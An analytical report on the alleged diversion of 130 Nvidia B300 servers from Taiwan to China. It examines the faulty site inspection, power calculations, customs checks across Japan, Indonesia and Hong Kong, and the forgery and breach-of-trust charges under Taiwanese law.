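None of BIS's eleven red flags concerns who pays. The guidance refers readers to an older, more general list of warning signs, but a seller who checked only the new list could have missed what may have been the best evidence in this case. Asking the distributor for proof that the end customer paid would help, though a dishonest distributor could forge that too. Confirmation directly from the bank would be harder to fake.

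### The inspection of September 2025

A site inspection should establish that the data center exists, that it can run the servers, and that the buyer has a right to put them there. Good evidence would be a signed lease for particular racks (the metal cabinets that hold servers), the electrical capacity and cooling available to those racks, and a contract for the network connection. The inspectors should also see the space themselves.

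Flying Tiger named a site belonging to Chief Telecom, the data-center company. According to prosecutors, it had a price quotation for space there rather than a lease. Anyone can ask for a quotation, and it normally commits neither side to anything, so even a genuine one from a well-known company may not show that the customer will move in.

SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* instead describes a fictitious lease and a faked appearance of a working data center. The group may have used a quotation at one stage and a false lease at another, or the broadcaster may have summarized loosely. The difference could matter in court, since forging a lease is more clearly a crime than overstating what a quotation meant.

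The inspection took place in September 2025. Prosecutors say the site did not have the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 servers, and that the defendants knew it. 王 reported that Chang then emailed senior people at Nvidia, saying the verification was complete and asking them to approve the order. Once they approved it, Supermicro agreed to sell.

Headquarters staff therefore relied on a colleague's word that the check had been done. "Complete" might mean only that the visit had taken place. If Nvidia had required the lease, the site's electrical capacity and photographs of the empty racks with the request, staff would have had to look at them before approving the order. A false answer would also have required more forged documents, which investigators could later find.

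Calling Chief Telecom might not have been enough. One of the defendants, surnamed Tsai, is a project manager there, and the wrong person could have given a reassuring answer. The company's finance department would have been a better place to ask, because it would know whether a tenant was paying the large monthly bill for housing 130 AI servers.

### How much power 130 servers need

The alleged shortage of power can be checked with arithmetic. Nvidia lists a power draw of about 14 kilowatts for the DGX B300, its own server with eight B300 chips. Supermicro's B300 servers use the same eight-chip board, so they should draw about as much.

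130 servers × 14 kW = 1,820 kW

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and the building needs more electricity to remove it. Some is also lost in transformers and backup batteries. An allowance of 40 percent for cooling and losses is a reasonable assumption for a rented data center:

1,820 kW × 1.4 = 2,548 kW, or about 2.5 megawatts

An allowance of 30 percent would give 2.4 megawatts and one of 50 percent would give 2.7.

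Data centers commonly rent space by the rack, with a fixed amount of power for each. Halls built for ordinary servers typically supply 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack, while newer halls designed for AI supply several times as much. A conventional hall with 100 racks at 8 kilowatts each would have 800 kilowatts for customers' equipment. The landlord supplies the cooling separately, so only the power the servers draw counts toward the 800 kilowatts.

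| Servers | Power drawn by the servers | Power including cooling | Share of the hall's 800 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first delivery) | 28 kW | 39 kW | 3.5% |
| 66 (first and second) | 924 kW | 1,294 kW | 116% |
| 130 (all three) | 1,820 kW | 2,548 kW | 228% |

The full order would need more than two such halls. Each server draws 14 kilowatts, but each rack supplies only eight, so the operator would have to rewire the room or leave about half the racks empty.

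Focus Taiwan doesn't report how much power was available at Chief Telecom, and a big enough hall could have handled the order. But if the site resembled the conventional hall in this example, the shortage was so large that a technician would have noticed it by comparing the power on the server's datasheet with the power in the lease. The table also shows that the two servers in the first delivery would fit almost anywhere, so a visitor could have seen them running at Chief Telecom and learned nothing about the other 128.

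The alleged lack of bandwidth is less conclusive than a lack of power. Servers cannot run without enough power, but they can still process data brought in on disks if their outside connection is slow. They would, however, be of little use to remote customers.

BIS's tenth red flag, which closely fits these allegations, is a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the power, cooling or space to run the servers. The flag applies to data centers of any size. The guidance also says that data centers able to run 10 megawatts or more of such servers deserve additional scrutiny, because they could train large models for Chinese companies. The Flying Tiger order was far below that level. A compliance department that focused on the biggest sites would have paid little attention to it, although 130 servers contain 1,040 of the most powerful chips Nvidia sells.

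### Sales staff who check their own sales

Prosecutors say that sales personnel and technicians were responsible for the inspection. This creates a conflict of interest even when everyone is honest. A salesperson who rejects a site loses the order, in this case one worth about US$40 million, annoys the customer and has to explain the missed target. That pressure can lead a salesperson to accept a quotation as if it were a lease, even without a bribe.

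Nvidia and Supermicro were supposed to inspect together, which seemed to be a safeguard. Two inspectors are better than one if different mistakes would hurt each of them, but both companies and the distributor stood to earn money from the same sale. The technicians were in a better position to object, though they worked for the same two companies.

According to 王, the indictment also alleges that during the second stage of deliveries, Supermicro's Wang hinted to a colleague, Lin, that he knew servers from Lin's order were going to China. Prosecutors say Lin agreed to give Wang a share of the proceeds to keep the matter secret. If so, Supermicro lost its best chance of learning from its own staff where the servers were going. Focus Taiwan mentions no such payment to Chang, so the alleged motive at Nvidia is less clear.

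BIS recommends two kinds of evidence that do not depend on the buyer. One is a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure for the servers. The other is a site visit by the supplier or independent certified auditors. The seller usually pays the auditors, but they can be paid whether or not the sale goes ahead.

To provide a written statement, someone at Chief Telecom would have had to either admit the shortage or sign a lie. Whether that would have stopped the sale depends on who signed, given the charge against the project manager. The recommendation on visits has a bigger gap, because BIS offers auditors as an alternative to the supplier's own visit but does not say which of the supplier's employees should go. An inspection by Nvidia and Supermicro sales staff therefore followed the advice as written. Sending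 compliance staff with no stake in the order would also have followed it, and would have removed most of the conflict of interest.

The guidance was also not binding. Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, as part of its limits on remote use. This makes it harder for an exporter to defend a superficial check, but a false report from an inspector would still defeat the requirement.

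### The companies' replies

Prosecutors charged neither Nvidia nor Supermicro. They allege that employees deceived both companies. Both have largely responded as victims, but they disagree about whose controls needed improvement.

Supermicro gave its fullest account of the events in Taiwan in a July 1 letter to customers, *Taiwan Business Update* (2026). Chief revenue officer Matt Thauberger, who signed it, wrote that the authorities had confirmed that the company was not a target and that it had been helping them for several months. Investigators had questioned four of its Taiwanese employees. Supermicro gave the investigators access to the employees' desks and devices and immediately put all four on leave. Thauberger also described managing "a multi-tier distribution model" as a challenge for the whole industry. This fairly describes the problem with Albatron, but Supermicro also chose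 to sell through distributors.

On August 20, four days before the indictment in Keelung, Supermicro (2026) announced the results of an investigation by its independent directors. The company said it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development, and disciplined others, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It also said that its board had adopted every recommendation for improving export compliance and that some had already been carried out, but it did not describe them.

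That investigation concerned the American case against Liaw and two others, so its findings do not address the Taiwanese charges. The findings are also narrowly worded, in that the directors did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". In Taiwan, the company sold through a distributor to a local firm on the whitelist, so the directors' statement could be accurate even if the prosecutors in Keelung are right about every server.

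Another reason not to rely on it too heavily is that it was the second internal investigation in two years to clear the company's management, as Gerut (2026) pointed out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The first, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at Supermicro knew of a diversion. US prosecutors allege that Liaw's scheme was under way at the time. Gerut also noted that the August announcement gave few details and did not mention Taiwan.

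After the 2024 investigation, a board committee recommended that Supermicro appoint a chief compliance officer and expand its legal department, according to Fortune (2026). By August 2026 the company had a chief compliance officer, who was overseeing a review of its export compliance with the general counsel. Neither post has much effect if salespeople can still approve their own customers, and Supermicro has not said publicly whether they can.

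Nvidia at first treated the affair as Supermicro's problem. Jensen Huang arrived in Taipei on the Saturday after the first arrests and told reporters at the airport, "We insist our partners are compliant", according to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*. He hoped Supermicro would "enhance and improve" its compliance, the Miami Herald's *Nvidia CEO delivers sharp message after Super Micro lands in hot water* reported. Two months later, investigators searched an Nvidia manager's home. The resulting charges are the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026).

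By then Nvidia was already reviewing its procedures, according to the Digitimes article *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026). On the day of the indictment, Nvidia spokesman Patrick Rutherford promised to help the Taiwanese authorities "resolve the allegations as quickly as possible".

Nvidia later said it had found no sign that Chang knew of the diversion. That would help Chang in court, but it is a weaker defense of the company's inspection procedure. If prosecutors are right about the site and Chang honestly believed the verification was complete, nobody had to corrupt Nvidia's part of the check for it to fail. An employee acting in good faith would have told headquarters that a data center was ready for 130 servers when it had neither the racks nor the power for them.

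## Checking shipments at the border and in transit

After Supermicro released the 130 servers, Taiwan's customs officers were the next people outside the sale who could stop them. On September 8, 2025, the president of Flying Tiger completed an end-user statement that gave Taiwan as the place of installation, 葉 reported. Any export, even to a legitimate buyer, would have contradicted that statement, but the contradiction was hard to spot because Supermicro held the statement and customs held the export papers.

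### What the exporter declares

A Taiwanese export declaration lists the buyer and destination, along with the goods' value, quantity, weight and tariff code. A customs computer then assigns the declaration to one of three channels. Goods in channel C1 leave without further review. In C2 an officer reads the supporting documents, and in C3 officers also examine the cargo. Customs has to be selective because opening every crate would halt a busy port.

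International tariff codes group data-processing machines broadly, so a B300 server worth US$312,000 can share a code with a web server worth a few thousand dollars. An officer needs the model or specifications to tell them apart. In May, prosecutors alleged that the exporters had also declared the goods under a false name. If they did, an officer would have had to notice something else odd or open the crates to identify the servers.

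Exporters also need a permit for some goods, which Taiwan calls strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). They need one if the goods' technical characteristics match an entry on the government's control list, or if the buyer or intended use gives officials reason for concern. Taiwan keeps a list of foreign organizations that call for extra care. *Five Checks for Transit Trade in AI Servers* (Hamamoto, 2026) compares this list, which then had 11,664 entries, with Japan's equivalent, which had 835. Taiwan's list includes the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, but it doesn't help against companies that have never attracted attention, such as the Japanese firm that Flying Tiger allegedly took over in February 2025.

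The economics ministry's trade administration, rather than customs, decides whether to grant the permit. Applicants must supply an assurance about the end use, a checklist of signs of an abnormal transaction, the commercial documents, the technical specifications and information about the end user, according to *台湾、AIサーバー不正輸出事件でNVIDIA・Supermicroの関係者含む9人起訴* (三村, 2026), a Japanese summary of the prosecutors' announcement. The application therefore has to explain who will use the goods and for what, information mostly missing from the export declaration, which records where the goods are going next.

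Taiwanese courts expect exporters to do much of this checking themselves. In a case against GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) found that the company had a duty to set up export-control procedures, train its employees and audit their compliance. One sales manager there could approve and arrange shipments of up to 100 units. That duty makes sense for a company whose employee might break the rules without its knowledge, but it offers no protection if the people running the exporter planned the diversion, as prosecutors allege in Keelung.

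### Where the 130 servers went

Prosecutors have accounted for every server. The table uses the numbers that the Associated Press reported from their announcement.

| Outcome | Servers | Share of all 130 | Share of the 74 delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached China through Indonesia | 50 | 38.5% | 67.6% |
| Went directly to China | 16 | 12.3% | 21.6% |
| Reached China through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | 6.2% | 10.8% |
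| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | 43.1% | – |

Japan was the first transit country that reporters identified, in May, because investigators had caught the group using it. Only about one in nine of the delivered servers went through Japan, the fewest of any transit country. Two-thirds of the deliveries went through Indonesia, which was not publicly named until the indictment. The shipments that officials catch can give a poor picture of how smugglers usually work.

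The exporter had declared the last shipment of 56 servers for Japan, according to The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. If that shipment had left, Japan would have handled 64 machines, almost half the total, and moved ahead of Indonesia, which handled 50.

Bloomberg's sources said in May that one shipment had already passed through Japan before officers intercepted a second, according to Asia Times. The second was seven times as large, so the first shipment, of eight, may have been a trial run, though prosecutors have not described it that way.

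The potential profit gave the group a strong reason to try the larger shipment. 三村 reported that prosecutors deducted the cost of the servers when they calculated the US$21.2 million gain, so the figure is profit. At about US$286,000 per server, the eight sent through Japan earned about US$2.3 million, and the other 56 would have earned another US$16 million. This is consistent with The Next Web's report that a B300 server sells in China for roughly double the US price. Shipping the servers through one or two extra countries would cost little compared with that profit.

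The 16 servers that went directly to China are in some ways the most awkward for Taiwan. No foreign warehouse or intermediary hid their route after they left the island, and the only other customs service involved was China's, which has no duty to enforce American rules. Beijing does block some Nvidia products for its own reasons, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China* mentioned an order to Chinese customs officers to stop the H200. It is not publicly clear how the exporter declared the 16 servers or whether anyone in Taiwan looked at the paperwork.

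### Why customs stopped the last shipment

Customs officers found irregularities in the shipment of 56 servers to Japan, the Taipei Times reported. They then asked for an SHTC permit, according to 三村, and the case came to light before the exporter received one. A coast guard photograph published by Lin and colleagues shows Supermicro servers in a Keelung warehouse on May 20, the day of the first searches.

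Officials have not said what the irregularities were or on what legal grounds they asked for the permit. Hamamoto wrote that in October 2026 the economics ministry was still considering whether to add AI servers to the goods it restricts by public notice. Customs may have relied on the servers' technical specifications or on doubts about the buyer.

It is also unclear why this shipment was questioned when 74 servers had already got through. One possible reason is its size. At the prosecutors' valuation, the 56 machines were worth about NT$560 million, compared with NT$80 million for the eight sent earlier by the same route. A large, expensive consignment to a company with little trading history should stand out more than a small one.

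The other obvious possibility is that customs had a tip. Supermicro credited its own cooperation for the May arrests and seizure, and said in its July 1 letter that this cooperation went back several months. If "several" means three or more, the cooperation started by early April, well before the searches, and customs officers might then have known which exporter to watch. But Supermicro has an interest in taking credit, and prosecutors have publicly attributed the stop to customs. Both accounts could be true, since a tip may have led an officer to read the papers closely.

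If officers spotted the problem unaided, the ordinary border check can work, and Taiwan should find out why it missed the earlier shipments. If they acted on a tip, the check might well have missed this shipment too.

The permit request kept the servers in Taiwan while officials waited for an explanation, but it was not a finding that the servers were bound for China. The ministry never had to decide whether the explanation was good enough. A false one might have been hard to detect, because the buyer was a real company in a friendly country. Hamamoto also argues that a declared Japanese data center can make a Taiwanese permit easier to obtain.

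A permit application has to describe the end user, so the fake websites that some defendants allegedly created would have been useful in one. An official could check the description by asking the Japanese data center whether it expected 56 servers and had enough electricity to run them.

An even simpler check in Taiwan would have been to call Supermicro, the manufacturer, with the serial numbers. Its records listed Flying Tiger as the machines' end user and Taiwan as their location, but an application to send them to Japan would have had to name another user in another country. The call would have exposed the conflict without anyone having to prove a link to China.

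### Japan

Eight servers allegedly arrived in Japan and then left for Hong Kong. Japan had legal grounds to examine the second shipment under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which requires exporters to get permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for goods on a control list. A "catch-all" rule can extend this requirement to unlisted goods when the destination or end user raises a military concern.

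Japan tightened the catch-all rule on October 9, 2025, a few months before the Taiwanese shipments began. According to Hamamoto, it designated certain goods, including integrated circuits, for closer attention. A B300 chip is an integrated circuit, but the exporter in this case was shipping complete servers, and METI would have to decide whether the designation covers a chip inside a larger machine. The rule also depends on somebody knowing or suspecting who the real user is, so an exporter that hides the user from METI can keep the rule from being applied.

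Under the law, a company that arranges sales between two foreign countries may also need METI's permission, even if the goods never formally enter Japan. This could matter here because the Japanese company that the group allegedly controlled might have bought the servers on paper while they sat in a bonded warehouse, where importers can store goods before paying duty. The public record does not show whether that happened or at what point inside Japan the servers' destination changed.

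Japan's METI and Customs Bureau did not comment on the case in May and would not confirm that they had been in touch with Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware. By November 6, Hamamoto had found no announced response from METI, customs or the National Police Agency. Japan may be investigating privately, and a request for help from Taiwanese prosecutors would normally be confidential.

三村 cautions that the goods' passage through Japan does not show that any outside company or freight handler there knew about the scheme. Forwarding a crate with complete papers from Yokohama to Hong Kong is routine warehouse work.

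Hamamoto points out that trade between Taiwan and Japan is so normal that customs filters are unlikely to treat it as high-risk. That is plausible, and it would explain why the group wanted a company in Japan. Yet the only shipment that Taiwanese customs is known to have stopped was declared for Japan, while 16 servers went straight to China. The destination country's reputation did not determine which servers got through in this case.

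### Indonesia

The 50 servers that went through Indonesia made up most of the alleged trade and were worth about US$15.6 million before the markup. Less is known about them than about the other servers. Prosecutors' published account does not establish whether they entered Indonesia as imports, waited in a bonded area or only changed ships.

What Indonesian officials could have checked depends on how the servers passed through the country. If a local company imported them, it would have had to declare its name, its tax number and the value of the goods, and account for any duty and tax. Customs could have asked which data center was expecting the servers, and noticed when the same company exported them again. If the servers were held in a bonded area, there would be a record of who stored them and who took them away. If the crates only changed ships, officials might have seen little more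 than a cargo manifest, and would have had no Indonesian buyer to question.

Indonesia's legal powers were also weaker than Japan's. Its customs law lets officers inspect goods and punish false declarations, but the country has long regulated sensitive exports such as weapons and nuclear materials through separate rules, without a general law on dual-use technology (civilian goods with military uses). An Indonesian officer who found fifty correctly described AI servers on their way to China might have had no grounds under Indonesian law to hold them, since a US license was a matter for the exporter and the US government.

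Indonesia is not known to have announced an inquiry or commented on the indictment. This is weak evidence that it has not acted, since the Indonesian link became public only in August and customs investigations can run for months without publicity.

The US rule of November 2026 moves the check earlier by requiring a license for most sales of B300 servers to Indonesian companies before the servers leave Taiwan. This gives American officials a chance to question the buyer, which Indonesian officials may not have under Indonesian law. The rule would help only if the exporter declared Indonesia as the destination and described the servers truthfully, and the papers that Supermicro saw showed these servers staying in Taiwan.

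### Hong Kong and mainland China

Hong Kong was the last stop for the eight servers from Japan before they reached the mainland. It has its own customs service and its own licensing system for strategic goods, under the Import and Export Ordinance. But its control list follows those of the international export-control groups, and its government does not enforce restrictions that another country imposes alone, such as a US ban on selling B300 servers to China.

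Hong Kong's customs officers have used the ordinance to seize goods. 香港海關's *進出口條例（第 60 章）通知書* (2024), a public notice from the customs department, records that officers seized a network router and several controllers at an airport cargo terminal in June 2024. 香港海關's *進出口條例(第 60章)通知書* (2026) records the seizure of 71 items from an export container at the Kwai Chung port in December 2025. In each case the owner had 30 days to contest the confiscation. Neither seizure has any known connection to the Keelung case, but both show that officers can seize exports when they suspect a breach of local law.

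For the eight servers, such a breach would probably have to be a false declaration or a missing Hong Kong license. A Hong Kong officer would not find their onward journey to the mainland suspicious in itself, because mainland China is Hong Kong's main trading partner and the local controls do not exist to keep technology from it. The officer would see the servers' arrival from Japan as a routine import, even though an American official would see it as the moment they reached a prohibited destination.

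No Hong Kong inquiry into the servers is publicly known. When a foreign journalist asked about the arrests on May 22, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that it was not a foreign-affairs question and added, "I'm not aware of that", Asia Times reported. Taiwan is unlikely to get much evidence from Hong Kong or mainland China, so records from Japan and Indonesia are more valuable.

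### What shared customs records would add

Even if everyone along the Japanese route had filled in the customs forms truthfully, no single customs service would have held the whole story.

| Place | What its records would show | What it would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Eight servers left for a company in Japan | That they soon left Japan |
| Japan | Eight servers arrived from Taiwan and left for Hong Kong | That the buyer had promised to install them in Taiwan |
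| Hong Kong | Eight servers arrived from Japan and left for the mainland | What the exporter had told officials in Taiwan |

Each of these entries describes trade that looks lawful, since companies do resell equipment, return it for repair and supply Asian customers from regional warehouses. Hamamoto considers this the hardest problem for Japanese firms, because an honest freight company sees its own customer's papers but knows little about the earlier or later steps. The separate US investigation of servers that allegedly passed through Thailand, described in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), involves the same problem on a much larger scale.

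A made-up example shows how much a second country's records could help. Suppose Taiwan sends 10,000 consignments of servers to Japan in a year and smugglers are behind 10 of them. Customs has a screening rule that flags 90 percent of the smugglers' consignments and, by mistake, 5 percent of the honest ones:

10 × 0.90 = 9 smuggled consignments flagged

9,990 × 0.05 = about 500 honest consignments flagged

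Only 9 of the 509 flagged consignments, or 1.8 percent, are worth stopping. Officers who investigate them all will spend nearly the whole year investigating honest exporters, and they may reasonably start to clear flagged consignments without checking them.

Now suppose Japan tells Taiwan which of the 509 consignments later left for Hong Kong. All nine smuggled ones did. If 1 percent of the honest ones did too, that adds about five:

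9 ÷ (9 + 5) = 64 percent

The same officers now have 14 cases to look into, and most are real. The percentages are invented, and the true ones could be much less favorable, especially if honest firms often re-export servers or if Japan's records describe the goods differently. But the example shows why Japan's record of a shipment to Hong Kong can be much more useful to someone who also knows what the exporter declared in Keelung.

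Sharing of this kind comes too late to stop the first shipment, because Japan can report a departure only after the servers have gone, but it can help stop a second. If Taiwan had learned that eight servers had left Japan for Hong Kong, it would have had good reason to question 56 more headed for Japan. On the Indonesian route, sharing would have helped only if the 50 servers traveled in more than one consignment, with enough time between consignments for the warning to arrive.

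Taiwan and Japan have a channel for such exchanges. They lack formal diplomatic relations, but the associations that serve in place of their embassies signed a customs assistance agreement in 2017. To use it for routine matching, both sides would have to agree on what commercial information they may disclose. Companies can fairly expect to keep their customers and prices private, so a sensible system might exchange only the model, serial number and next destination of a few controlled products.

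Serial numbers would also make the matching more reliable. Tariff codes cover too many kinds of computer, and a consignment of 50 servers can be split into smaller ones along the way. Each server's serial number stays the same unless somebody tampers with it, and the manufacturer knows which customer received that machine. If exporters had to put these numbers on their declarations, Taiwanese customs could check them against Supermicro's sales records before the goods left, without waiting for a foreign government. The check would have flagged the first server to leave, if the exporter had declared it as a server. Officers would still have to open crates to catch false descriptions.

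## Prosecuting the export under Taiwanese law

Customs officers held back the last 56 servers by asking for an SHTC permit, but prosecutors charged nobody with exporting without one. The Taipei Times (2026), citing the prosecutors' statement, reported that they instead charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery. They did so because Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for many exports but does not make it a crime to export without one.

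### What the Foreign Trade Act punished

Article 13 of the Act forbids exporting SHTC without a permit and requires exporters to declare the end use and end user truthfully. The penalty for violating it depends mainly on the destination. Under Article 27, an exporter who sends SHTC to a "restricted area" without a permit can go to prison for up to five years. The government names these areas by public notice. The list includes North Korea and Iran. It also includes China, but only for about a dozen kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as lithography and etching machines. China's listing does not cover finished chips or the servers that contain them.

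For exports to any other destination, Article 27-2 provides only administrative penalties. The trade administration can fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its right to trade for up to a year, or cancel its registration. The maximum fine is less than a third of the price of one B300 server.

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of foreign organizations of concern, and Taiwanese firms have since needed government permission to do business with them, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Other Chinese customers faced no such general requirement. The same article, by Bloomberg, described a plan to restrict AI chip sales to every customer in China, which would let Taiwan prosecute chip smuggling to China as a crime "for the first time". If that is right, even selling to Huawei without permission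 was not previously a crime.

| Export from Taiwan in early 2026 | Permit | Penalty for going without |
|---|---|---|
| Listed chipmaking equipment to China | Necessary | Up to five years in prison |
| Other SHTC to China, Japan or Indonesia | Necessary | Administrative |
| AI servers to Huawei or SMIC | Necessary | Administrative |
| Goods outside the SHTC rules to an unlisted Chinese company | Not necessary | None under this Act |

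Prosecutors have not publicly named the Chinese customers for the 74 servers. Even if one of them was Huawei, the export papers would have listed a buyer in Japan or Indonesia, so a customs computer would have found no match.

A criminal ban on the exports would not have raised the maximum sentence, since Article 27 carries the same five years that prosecutors are seeking for Chang, the Nvidia manager. But it would have made the case much easier to prove. Prosecutors would have needed to show that the goods required a permit, that the exporter had none, and that the defendants knowingly sent them to China. Instead they have to prove what duties employees owed their employers, what those employees knew, and what the companies lost.

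### Why customs could still ask for a permit

Customs can refuse to release goods until the exporter produces the required permit, whether the penalty for lacking one is prison or a fine. The request for a permit is therefore consistent with the decision not to charge the export itself.

It is less clear whether a B300 server needed a permit at all. Taiwan's SHTC list largely follows the European Union's list of dual-use goods, which The Next Web noted does not cover advanced AI accelerators. The EU list does cover powerful computers, but it uses a measure of speed that suits weapons simulations better than AI. This measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies the speed by 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the type of processor. A computer needs a permit if the result is above 70 weighted teraflops.

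AI models run on much shorter numbers, and Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit hardware from the B300 to make room for more of the other kind. The company lists about 10 teraflops at 64 bits for the eight-chip board. Even with the higher weighting, the result is far below the limit:

10 × 0.9 = 9 weighted teraflops

The server's ordinary processors would add to this, but not enough to reach 70. The older B200 board, which is slower at most AI work, performs about 296 teraflops at 64 bits. With the lower weighting, that comes to 296 × 0.3 = 89, so only the older server needs a permit under this entry.

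This calculation uses datasheets, and officials may have relied on something else. Servers often contain encryption hardware, which has its own entry on the list, and an official can also ask for a permit because of doubts about the buyer. But if no entry applied and no official had such doubts about the earlier shipments, the first 74 servers may have left Taiwan without breaking the permit rules, which would have given a prosecutor good reason to look for a different charge.

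### The offenses and the alleged facts

Press reports use the term "forgery", which is the heading of a chapter of Taiwan's Criminal Code that contains several offenses with different penalties. The table lists separately the two offenses that best fit the alleged facts, along with the securities charge, which concerns only the money taken from the distributor Albatron.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | Alleged facts that fit |
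|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of trust (Criminal Code, Article 342) | The defendant managed someone's affairs, broke that duty for unlawful gain or to cause harm, and caused a loss | Five years | Chang reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro's Lin helped the buyer through the review |
| Forging a private document (Article 210) | The defendant made a document in another's name without authority, and it could cause harm | Five years | A fictitious lease, if someone made it in Chief Telecom's name without permission |
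| False entry in a business document (Article 215) | The defendant knowingly wrote something false in a document made in the course of business, and it could cause harm | Three years | The end-user statement gave Taiwan as the place of installation |
| Aggravated breach of trust (Securities and Exchange Act, Article 171) | A director, supervisor or manager of a company that issues securities broke a duty or took assets for gain, and cost the company at least NT$5 million | Ten years, with a minimum of three | False invoices took about NT$39 million from Albatron |

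Using a false document carries the same penalty as making it, under Article 216. This matters because people other than the signer allegedly handled the end-user statement.

葉 gives the most detailed account of who did what. Lin allegedly told Flying Tiger how Supermicro reviewed such orders so the firm could prepare its papers in advance, and put the firm in touch with Chang to request an allocation of servers. Lu of Albatron arranged for the order to go through the distributor. Tsai, the project manager at Chief Telecom, had the job of making it look as if Flying Tiger rented a server room there.

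Flying Tiger's president, surnamed Chen, signed the end-user statement on September 8, 2025. It also contained promises to obey US export controls and not to pass the servers to anyone under US sanctions. Two days later Chang, Lin, Lu and Chen visited the site with a man surnamed Wang, who ran a trading company and is not the Wang from Supermicro. Colleagues from Nvidia and Supermicro who knew nothing of the plan went with them. Lin and Lu then passed on the false statement.

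Those unsuspecting colleagues could be important witnesses. They can tell the court what Chang and Lin said at the site, and whether anyone asked about the power supply. But a defense lawyer can also ask them how obvious the problem was if honest technicians saw the same room and raised no objection.

### What Nvidia and Supermicro lost

Chang is accused of breach of trust against Nvidia, and Lin and his colleague Wang of breach of trust against Supermicro. Chen and Tsai worked for neither company, but Article 31 lets prosecutors charge them as joint offenders with someone who did. The court may then give them a lighter sentence. If the court acquitted Chang, Lin and Wang of breach of trust, the charge against Chen and Tsai would fail too, unless prosecutors could base it on a duty to Albatron or Chief Telecom.

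Loss is the harder element to prove. Albatron allegedly paid Supermicro in advance on Flying Tiger's behalf, and Nvidia had already sold its chips to Supermicro. On an ordinary reading of their accounts, both companies made money from the deal.

Prosecutors said the defendants had increased "corporate compliance costs" and severely damaged Taiwan's international image. Damage to Taiwan's image cannot satisfy Article 342, since the country's reputation does not belong to either employer, though a judge could consider it in sentencing. Compliance costs fit the article better. Taiwan's Supreme Court has interpreted loss to include profits that a company could have expected to make. The Next Web reported that Nvidia has cut more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, and some of them would presumably have bought servers.

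The defense can reply that these costs came from the discovery of the scheme and from the companies' own decisions afterwards. The sale itself brought in the full price. Prosecutors might do better to point to the legal risk that the employees created. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction:

74 servers × US$312,000 × 2 = about US$46 million

But this is the maximum fine, and no US agency has announced a penalty against either company over these servers, so a Taiwanese judge may hesitate to count a potential fine.

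If prosecutors prove the employees' intent but the court finds no loss, it can still convict them of attempted breach of trust, which Article 342 also punishes. The court may then reduce the sentence.

"Unlawful gain" may also be hard to prove. Taiwan did not treat selling the servers to China as a crime, so a defendant could argue that the profit was lawful under Taiwanese law, even if American officials objected to it. Prosecutors could respond that Flying Tiger got the servers only by promising not to resell them, and had no right to a profit that depended on breaking that promise. That seems the better argument, but it relies more on the sellers' terms than on any export law.

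The accounts of the indictment do not mention fraud, probably because Supermicro was not cheated out of money, even though the buyer lied to it. Fraud by three or more people acting together carries up to seven years in prison in Taiwan, so prosecutors had an incentive to charge it if they thought it would succeed.

### When a false end-user statement is forgery

Under Taiwanese law, whether a document is forged under Article 210 depends on who made it, not on whether its contents are true. A clerk who signs the manager's name without permission commits forgery even if the contents are accurate. Chen allegedly signed for Flying Tiger, the company he ran, so the statement came from the firm named on it and was not forged in this sense, even though its contents were false.

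Article 215 covers documents with false contents, as long as the document belongs to the defendant's business. Flying Tiger dealt in servers, so a form it had to fill in to buy them ought to qualify. A lawyer could object that the form was a one-off declaration to a supplier, unlike the invoices or stock records a firm produces every day.

The statement Chen signed included a promise to install servers in Taiwan. Because plans can change, prosecutors need evidence of what he intended on September 8 to show that he lied when he signed it. They allege that the group had taken over a Japanese company in February and agreed on an export plan in July, which would make an innocent change of plan hard to believe. The claim that Flying Tiger had rented space at Chief Telecom is easier to test because it depends on whether the company had a lease that day.

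If Chief Telecom really issued the price quotation, the document was genuine and its contents may have been accurate. Presenting it as a lease was deceptive, but that alone does not make it a false document. The fictitious lease that SETN described would be much stronger evidence, especially if someone put Chief Telecom's name on it without authority. Even then, the court would have to decide what Tsai was entitled to sign as a project manager at the company.

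Chang's email could also fall under Article 215. Taiwanese law treats electronic records as documents, and reporting on a customer inspection was part of a sales manager's work. The court would have to decide whether "complete" in the email referred to the site or only to the visit.

The export papers are a separate set of documents. SETN reported that the defendants had used forged customs documents, and in May prosecutors alleged that the exporter had misnamed the goods. A false description of the cargo is a simpler lie than a false plan, and the court can check it by comparing the declaration with the contents of the crates. But a false description would not show that Chang or the Supermicro managers knew what the exporter wrote months after they had approved the sale.

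Forgery is easier to prove than breach of trust in one respect. The document only has to be capable of harming someone, so prosecutors do not need to show that Supermicro lost any money. But if breach of trust failed and only Article 215 remained, the maximum sentence for a single offense would fall from five years to three.

### If a company had known

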